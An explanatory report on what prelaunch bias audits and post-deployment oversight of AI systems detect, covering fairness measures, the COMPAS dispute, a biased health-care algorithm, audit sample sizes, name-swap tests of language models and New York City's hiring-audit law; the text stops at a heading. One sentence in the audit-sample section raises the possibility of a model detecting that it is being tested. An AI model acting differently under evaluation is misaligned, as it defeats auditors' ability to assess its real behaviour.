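# Prelaunch audits and post-deployment oversight of AI systems: what each catches and what each misses

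## What is checked before launch, what is checked after, and what counts as bias?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help employers choose applicants, doctors read scans and courts decide whom to hold before trial, and chatbots give advice to the public. All of these systems make mistakes, and some are biased, meaning roughly that their mistakes or favourable treatment are spread unevenly and unfairly across groups of people. Organisations look for these faults before release through audits and tests, and after release through monitoring, complaints and investigation. A common view is that audits before launch catch glaring errors but miss the subtle bias that emerges as people use a system, and that oversight after launch catches that bias.

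### The two kinds of check

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. A prelaunch audit takes place before the system's release or use. The auditor might run the system on past cases with known results, or on pairs of inputs that differ only in a name, and count the errors. Post-deployment oversight is a looser term for everything people do to find and correct faults after release. It consists of monitoring, which is the repeated measurement of a system in real use, along with complaints, incident reports, repeat audits, outside investigations and enforcement.

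There is more to check after launch. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, separate harms at the level of the model, the system around it and society. Speech recognition is one of their examples. Bench tests can show that a recogniser makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Whether those errors then distort court records depends on which courts use the transcripts and whether anyone corrects them, which testing the model alone cannot establish.

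In practice the two kinds of check overlap. A hospital may try a new tool on one ward for a month before adopting it. A software company may give a new chatbot to one user in a hundred and watch the results before widening the release. An auditor may repeat the same test every year, as New York City's law on hiring tools requires. Cen and Alur point out that a "prospective" audit need not come before release, because an auditor can try hypothetical cases on a system that has been running for years. For the study of bias, whether real users were reacting to the system during the measurement, and for how long, matters more than what the check is called. A week's trial on real users will show their first reactions but not their habits after six months.

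### Who checks, and with what access

An AI system usually has a developer, which builds it, and a separate deployer, which uses it on people or offers it to them. A chatbot company is often both, while an employer that buys screening software is only a deployer. Neither the developer nor the deployer has to do the checking itself. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Third-party auditors include regulators, journalists and non-profit groups.

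Access to an AI system varies widely among the people who check or use it. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, the developer's own teams typically have white-box access, meaning they can see the model's internals and the process that trained it. Trusted outside auditors tend to get grey-box access, which covers documentation, test protocols and some controlled testing. Regulators fall somewhere between these levels. Independent researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the outputs, but they are often the ones who encounter behaviour that never appeared in controlled testing.

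Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the auditor can attribute the results to the system itself, obtain them without trade secrets, and use the same test on quite different models. They concede that this access reveals nothing about what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice.

Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that external auditors can take part before launch only if the developer invites them or the law gives them access. After launch, anyone with an account can start testing. Independent evidence about AI systems therefore comes disproportionately from after release, which reflects when outsiders had access as well as when the faults arose.

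To find out whether a hiring tool treats groups differently, an auditor also needs to know who applied, which groups they belonged to, what the tool recommended and, ideally, how the people hired performed. The deployer is most likely to have those records, and the developer may have none of them, even with complete white-box access to its own model.

### Three measures of bias

*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, calls a technology biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups". Under this definition, a random error that loses one person a job is not bias, and neither is a systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome. Auditors can count systematic errors, but to decide which are unfair they have to choose a measure of fairness, and different measures give different results.

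Suppose a college tests software that predicts which applicants will pass a course. During the trial, the college admits every applicant regardless of the prediction, so it later learns whether each one passed. Researchers call these actual results the ground truth.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Software recommends | 60 | 40 |
| – of these, pass the course | 48 | 32 |
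| Software does not recommend | 40 | 60 |
| – of these, pass the course | 8 | 12 |

The simplest measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the software fails that test. The calculation needs no ground truth, so an auditor can do it on the day the software makes its first recommendations, or earlier on a set of test applicants.

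The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US employers and agencies have used for nearly 50 years, but its official standing is now uncertain. In an opinion of 9 June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law in the workplace, had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that even without the Guidelines, employers would still be liable for neutral-looking practices that hit one group harder. The ratio is also easy to compute, whatever its legal status.

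Error rates give a different view of the same table. In group A, 56 people pass the course, and the software failed to recommend 8 of them, or 14%. In group B, 44 pass, and the software failed to recommend 12, or 27%. By this measure, called the false negative rate, an able applicant from group B is almost twice as likely to be overlooked. The false positive rate, the share of people who fail the course whom the software recommended, is higher in group A, at 27% compared with 14% in group B. An auditor who compares error rates would report a bias against group B on both counts.

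Calibration means that a given score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. The software meets this standard. In both group A and group B, the pass rate is 80% among people the software recommended and 20% among the rest. An admissions officer who relied on the recommendations would have no statistical reason to read them differently for the two groups.

Measuring error rates and calibration requires knowing the true outcomes. Once the college admits only the people the software recommends, it never learns which of the others would have passed. An auditor can therefore compute the false negative rate easily in the trial before launch, but not from the college's records afterward.

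### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of conflicting bias measures concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dispute began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed over two years in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, so they did not need to run the software. They kept only those scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests within two years. They counted every score above "low" as a flag.

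COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. It had rated 48% of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded with a different measure, predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged defendants reoffend in each group. This is similar to calibration but applied at a single cut-off. ProPublica's own tables show similar shares, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that both sides were right about the numbers. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs, but its error rates were unequal across the range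 of cut-offs.

Chouldechova also showed why. Write $p$ for the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Out of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the score correctly flags $pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

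$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had the PPV and FNR that COMPAS had for defendants overall, the equation would still yield false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A score that met Northpointe's standard exactly would therefore still have most of the gap that ProPublica reported.

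Later work narrows this result but does not overturn it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to adjust COMPAS scores so that they stay calibrated while a single cut-off between high and low risk produces equal error rates for the two groups. The equation still applies, so predictive parity is lost at the cut-off, meaning that flagged defendants in the two groups reoffend at different rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a flaw in the data, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the PPV, on which Northpointe relied, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

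Northpointe's measure suits a judge who sees a high score and wants to know how often high scores prove correct. ProPublica replied to the company that things look very different to defendants, particularly those whom the score wrongly marks as future criminals. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whose risk of error should count. Vadlamani and colleagues say auditors need a clear specification of fairness, since without one they can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. This applies to audits both before and after launch.

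### How large, and when?

ProPublica found the COMPAS gap after the system had gone into use, but the calculation does not depend on how judges or defendants responded to the score. A developer with a few thousand past cases and their outcomes could have computed the same gap before release, so a bias found after release may have been present before it.

The size of a bias and the moment it arises can vary separately, though the common view conflates them. A CV screener that rejects everyone who attended a women's college has a large bias at launch, and a handful of test CVs would expose it. Suppose instead that the screener gives otherwise identical CVs two points fewer out of a hundred, on average, when the applicant's name is common in one ethnic group. This bias is also present at launch, but ordinary variation between scores hides it in any single pair of CVs. It is a subtle bias, meaning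 a systematic skew that shows only when an auditor compares many cases.

Bias that arises in use can be as obvious as the women's college rule and need no statistics to detect. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, users drew it into posting racist abuse, and the company withdrew it within a day. In the remaining case, bias arises in use but is small and builds slowly. Recruiters accept the screener's advice slightly more often when it favours graduates of universities they know, the employer retrains the software on the recruiters' choices, and the shortlist shifts towards those graduates by a fraction of a percentage point each month. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data that later shape its outputs. The skew was absent at launch, and the change in any one month is too small to stand out.

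### Emergent bias and the common view

The idea that some bias appears only in use is older than today's AI. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, divides bias into preexisting, technical and emergent. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, who may, for instance, unknowingly write software that suits boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from the design itself. A workshop report by Friedman and colleagues from the same year describes punch-card voting machines whose long written instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias arises when a finished system is used by people or in circumstances its designers did not plan for.

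One case of emergent bias was the software that matched American medical graduates to hospitals. Its designers worked at a time when few married couples applied together, and for couples the software considered the higher-rated partner's choices first. As more women entered medicine, more couples applied, and the unchanged rule often gave the lower-rated partner a poor placement. "Emergent" in this scheme describes only how a bias originates, so an emergent bias can still be substantial, as it was for these applicants.

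According to the workshop report, designers can almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when they create or introduce a system, while emergent bias may stay hidden until after the first release. This seems too optimistic about designers. If software learns from past hiring decisions to take two points off CVs with certain names, that penalty is preexisting bias, but a designer who tests fifty CVs will probably miss it.

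Vadlamani and colleagues also argue that tests before deployment identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave among real people, so auditing has to continue after release. That much is easy to accept, but the common view also holds that prelaunch audits miss small and emergent biases and that oversight after launch catches them. Either claim could be wrong without the other. The first is too pessimistic if a large enough test can find small biases, or if a developer can imitate real use well enough to provoke emergent ones. The second assumes that somebody is measuring the right quantity, against an early enough baseline, for long enough to see a slow change. Diakopoulos observes that some effects become visible only over an extended period, which makes them hard to audit. A yearly audit or a monthly dashboard could miss them as easily as a test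 before release.

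## What can an audit before launch detect?

The size of a bias is a poor guide to whether an audit before launch will catch it. Running enough cases can reveal even a small bias, but an audit can miss a large one if the auditor checks the system against the wrong standard.

### The steps of a bias audit

Suppose a hospital group plans to buy software that reads nurses' job applications and recommends whom to interview. Before signing, it hires an auditor to look for bias.

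The auditor first settles what the software is for and which groups to compare. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, call this step scoping and suggest doing it through a questionnaire or interviews with the company's staff. The intended use affects what counts as harm. A low score does an applicant little harm if recruiters will read every application and use the score only to decide the order, but it eliminates the applicant if they will read only the top fifty. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot settle the intended use, because its customers have not yet chosen their uses. Raman and colleagues therefore decline to prescribe a fairness outcome, such as a minimum impact ratio, for these models and ask each deployer to test the model in its own setting.

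The auditor then gathers test cases, which can be invented applications or past ones, ideally with a record of who turned out to be a good nurse. Past records often lack the applicants' race or sex. *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) describes an audit of a system for detecting faked videos, in which the auditors needed a demographic label for every face and body. Large American lenders often infer race from surname and ZIP code instead. Wrong guesses make a bias look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the labels in each of two equally large groups are wrong at random, a true gap of 15 percentage points will show up as 9.

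The auditor runs the software on the cases and compares the results across groups. Hall advises reducing the output to a yes or no, or to a single number, and starting with simple measures that have known thresholds, such as the impact ratio. If the records include true outcomes, the auditor can also compare error rates and calibration.

In a counterfactual test, the auditor gives the software two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the results. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference must come from that sign. The test doesn't require data on true outcomes or guesses about anyone's race.

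People should also test the software by hand, because some faults don't show up in the statistics. Hall gives the example of an applicant who cannot see the screen, has trouble typing, or has speech that the voice recognition cannot understand. The results may be balanced among everyone who completed the application, even though disabled applicants like these could not complete it. A tester who uses a screen reader could find such a fault in minutes.

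Finally, the auditor compares the results with a threshold and gives a verdict. Lam and colleagues want a definite verdict, such as pass or fail, so that regulators and customers can act on it. They also favour having the company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be able to judge their own work impartially. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only checks evidence also starts from the company's choice of cases and measures, and a bad choice can hide a bias completely.

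An audit verdict close to the pass mark can change when the audit is repeated. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different settings for the computer's arithmetic. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of sampling error included the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it did not. If auditors report the margin along with the verdict, readers can see whether it includes the pass mark.

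### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose the software recommends 50% of one group for interview and 35% of another, an impact ratio of 0.70. With 20 applicants in each group, that means 10 recommendations against 7, which could easily be chance. To choose a sample size, an auditor fixes two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of raising an alarm about software that treats both groups alike, and is usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and is usually 80%. If the true selection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

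$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 167 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,562 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | about 9,800 |

When the gap between two groups' recommendation rates is half as large, an auditor needs roughly four times as many applications to detect it. A few hundred applications are enough to detect a ratio of 0.70 between the rates, but a ratio of 0.96 requires nearly 20,000 across the two groups. Small samples also produce false alarms. If software recommends half of each group and the auditor tests only 50 people from each, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in four.

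Counterfactual tests need far fewer cases because each application serves as its own comparison. Suppose changing the name alters the recommendation in 4% of pairs, and three-quarters of those changes go against the same group. The gap is again two percentage points, but about 800 pairs are enough to detect it with the same significance and power. If the software is erratic and the recommendation differs in 20% of pairs, the auditor needs about 3,900 pairs to detect the same two-point gap.

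An auditor can generate thousands of pairs like these. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 paired job postings through each of 14 language models. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave callbacks 2.12 percentage points more often to names associated with White people than to names associated with Black people. A test of this size could have found this subtle bias before release. The direction reversed in later models, so an audit of one version is a poor guide to the next.

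Measures that depend on true outcomes are harder to scale up. The false negative rate, for example, is calculated only from applicants who would have made good nurses. If one applicant in five would have, an audit needs 835 applicants per group to find 167 of them. Someone also has to know how all the applicants would have turned out, which the auditor cannot make up.

Groups also shrink when the auditor divides them further. If 4% of applicants belong to an ethnic group and half of those are women, women from that group make up 2% of the pool. The auditor needs 8,350 applicants to find 167 of them. Comparing them with a very large group instead of an equally small one lowers the requirement to about 80 women, or 4,000 applicants, which is still a lot for one hospital group.

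Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for a test to detect a difference in how software treats it. If software rejects half of all applicants, it has to reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is statistically significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, as software for a popular job might, even rejecting every member of a group is not statistically significant unless the group has at least 35 members. Testing many small groups also produces more false alarms. Ten independent tests at 5% significance have a 40% chance of producing at least one, so auditors set a stricter threshold for each test, which requires larger samples.

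A clean result may therefore mean very little. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that it can occur because there is no bias, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small. They tested an audit procedure on artificial medical records in which they had planted bias. Although they generated 12,000 patients for each disease, the median group in the test data had 308 people, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 33 points, so they refused to call the result clean. Their tool for identifying the cause of a bias was right in all 144 cases when it examined the correct columns of data, but when given the wrong columns it missed all 48 cases of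 one type of bias and gave no warning.

An audit needs many tests to detect a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot insults users of one nationality in a fraction $r$ of conversations. The chance of seeing no such insult in $n$ independent tests is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/r$ (the rule of three). For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure, a developer needs about 300 tests, and for a one-in-ten-thousand failure, about 30,000. If the chatbot then holds ten million conversations a day, the rarer failure will occur about a thousand times on the first day. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a large experiment with artificial résumés, found rare effects of this kind, in which the applicant's name changed how a model summarised the résumé. The paper warns that smaller studies may miss them.

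Testers who choose tests where they expect failures, rather than at random, can find rarer failures than the rule of three suggests. But the rule holds only if testers recognise a failure when it happens and test conversations resemble real ones. That resemblance is doubtful when a model can detect that it is being tested.

### A large bias that would have passed

A larger sample would not have exposed the bias that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes. The study examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as specially trained nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, where a score above the 97th percentile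 automatically identified a patient for extra care.

At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for medical need. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. Even an accurate cost forecast therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

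To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients of both races at the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from this simulation, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and nearly double that, 26.7%, for one that predicted chronic illness.

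Doctors decided on enrolment for many patients below the automatic cut-off, so they could correct the scores to some extent, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The software would have passed most of the tests in an ordinary bias audit. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs, which it was designed to predict, would have found it well calibrated. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. By this measure, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "one could call the algorithm unbiased". The Society of Actuaries had used a similar measure, accuracy in predicting cost, to evaluate ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

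The impact ratio would have been misleading. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the software selected them more often than White patients. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.63 for White patients, so an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have reported a possible bias against the wrong group. A counterfactual test would have detected no bias, because race was not among the inputs and changing it could not change the score.

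The auditor needed to ask what the software predicts and whether that quantity reflects medical need equally well in every group. Ragnedda and Ruiu, who call the model's fault "competently predicting the wrong thing", propose that every audit name the proxies a system uses and explain why they represent its real goal. In this case the developer had a respectable explanation, since cost was the industry's usual target and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The auditor would therefore also have had to check the scores against a second measure of need, such as the number of chronic illnesses.

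As with the COMPAS gap, the developer could have found this bias before launch, because the software already used diagnoses as inputs. When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the developer then tried a prediction target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

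### Testing language models and agents

Many recent audits examine language models that screen applicants or advise on loans, and agents, which are programs that use such models to take actions as well as answer questions. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each profile six names in turn, chosen to suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models, three of them from Anthropic, made 7,909 decisions. Some instructions told the model to decide at once, and others told it to reason first or imagine a panel discussion. Each decision was a single response, so the test does not yet cover agents that work through many steps.

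The researchers calculated how likely their test is to detect shifts of different sizes. With 24 profiles, each run twice, it has a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, measured against the model's random variation between runs. For a shift of 0.5, the chance is only 66%. To detect the smaller shift reliably, they recommend 36 profiles, each run three times. Larger tests are affordable, since a full run of 1,080 decisions on one of the models cost about $2.20, and 20,000 decisions at that rate would cost about $40.

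Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, all in hiring, showed a consistent difference between the names after correction for the number of tests. In each, names associated with White men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. The four differences became significant only after the researchers doubled the number of profiles from 12 to 24. With only five names per group, the test cannot separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names, and Morla and colleagues consider the direction of the difference the finding least likely to replicate.

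One of the 34 combinations also fell below the four-fifths threshold, with an impact ratio of 0.774. The model assessed 24 profiles twice with each group's names. It advanced profiles with White men's names in 24 of 48 decisions (50.0%) and those with Black women's names in 31 of 48 (64.6%). One fewer favourable decision for Black women's names would have given a ratio of exactly 0.80, which passes.

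An earlier draft of the same paper reported a substantial bias because of a statistical mistake. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile with the typical gap between two runs on identical input, and the first was 2.4 times the second. But if random numbers follow a normal curve, the highest and lowest of six are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two are, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

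How an auditor asks a model to judge applicants can affect the results as much as the applicants' names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran gave language models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, but whether the models rated or ranked applicants affected the results as much as demographics did. An auditor who asks for ratings may therefore reach a different verdict from one who asks for rankings, and only one of those formats may match how the employer will use the model. Results can also depend on how much detail the test cases include. Morla and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked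 on bare test cases but stopped working when the cases included realistic context.

Names are also an imperfect signal of ethnicity. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names alone, the models judged people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, so a low score for those names might reflect assumptions about immigration as well as ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could often infer an applicant's ethnic and cultural background from the rest of the résumé, so removing the name would often not hide it. That does not prove the models use the information against anyone, but an auditor who changes only the name leaves those other signals untested.

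Morla and colleagues describe their test as a screen for use before deployment and call a pass "necessary-not-sufficient evidence of fairness." "Necessary" is too strong for the four-fifths part of the test, which uses so few decisions that an unbiased model can fall below 0.8 by chance. Morla and colleagues also warn companies not to present a pass as proof of legal compliance. To show compliance, an auditor has to compute impact ratios from the system's decisions about a deployer's real applicants. New York City requires employers to publish such ratios for their hiring tools.

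## Has New York City's compulsory bias audit worked?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to make employers audit commercial hiring software for bias. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of these audits, but cannot tell from them whether hiring in the city has become fairer. Few employers have published an audit, and the published ones measure too little to rule out bias. The law also allows employers to keep using a tool whose audit shows a large gap between groups.

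### What the law demands

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion, if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets this condition when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

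Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, and must repeat the audit every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data or other employers' records, according to Crowell's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*. Employers may not use software to guess candidates' race or sex, so the calculation excludes anyone who did not state them.

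A tool that nobody has used yet has no records. One objector raised this in *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a collection from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The first audit of a new tool therefore has to use test data, and only later audits can use data from real candidates. In effect, the law combines a prelaunch audit with a limited form of post-deployment oversight.

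*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required calculations. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the sample median in place of the selection rate. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports, and combinations of the two. Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

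The law does not require auditors to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy, or to check whether people with high scores do the job well. Cen and Alur add that the law leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A manager who distrusts the tool might correct a skewed score, but another might make the skew worse. The law also sets no pass mark, so even an impact ratio of 0.5 does not violate it.

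### How many employers published an audit?

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. 155 Cornell University students searched as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, drawn mainly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

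The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Two firms can use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer owed one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

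Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. The public can therefore learn little from the audits about hiring in general. The gap does not measure how many companies broke the law, because much of that software may fall outside it.

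Some employers appear to have had audits done without publishing them. In interviews for a companion study, several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Yet Wright and colleagues counted only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the reports they found. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before their study began.

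Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help whoever brought it. The risk of federal enforcement has probably fallen since then, given the move to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, but applicants can still sue.

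The law has also led some employers to stop using these tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some did so even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefit depends on how biased the human reviewers are, and no law requires employers to publish that information.

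### What did the published audits find?

In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, where nine of the 386 ratios were low, because those ratios came from only 13 distinct reports and as many as nine of the reports could have contained a low one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the comparisons with a low ratio, the tool had favoured a White group over a non-White one, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

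An audit that reports 20 or 30 ratios, some for small groups, will often include one below 0.8 by chance, so a low ratio does not prove bias. High ratios are no more conclusive, because many are based on poor data.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. One audit used a random number function to generate the applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither shows how the tool treats real people.

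Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.60. If the tool instead selected them all, Black applicants would have the higher selection rate.

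Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for a reader to rely on the published ratios.

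Audits can also pool data from several employers. This is legal and gives the auditor a larger sample, but a reader usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The researchers found many identical results in audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, all for tools made by the vendor HireVue. These audits probably drew on the same analysis.

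Pooling can also hide a large bias. Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, a company that sold audits, warned about this in a comment on DCWP's page for the city's draft rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), giving the example of a tool that is fair to nurses but discriminates among engineers. Suppose 800 women and 200 men apply for nursing jobs, and the tool recommends half of each group. For engineering jobs, 200 women and 800 men apply, and it recommends 20% of the women and 40% of the men.

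| | Women recommended | Men recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Engineering | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.95 |

The combined audit shows a slight advantage for women and passes the four-fifths rule, even though women who apply for engineering jobs are half as likely as men to be recommended. A reader would need separate results for each job to notice this disparity. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find out which jobs the tool had been used for.

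The requirement to repeat the audit every year is the part of the law best suited to catching bias that arises in use, but it has worked poorly. The researchers found only 13 follow-ups from 2024 to the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit, so they could not have shown any change since. Others used newer data but gave no version number for the tool, so nobody could tell whether a change in the ratios came from new software or new applicants. Some employers and auditors had also posted the new audit at the old one's web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the old audit could no longer compare the two.

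### What the median hides

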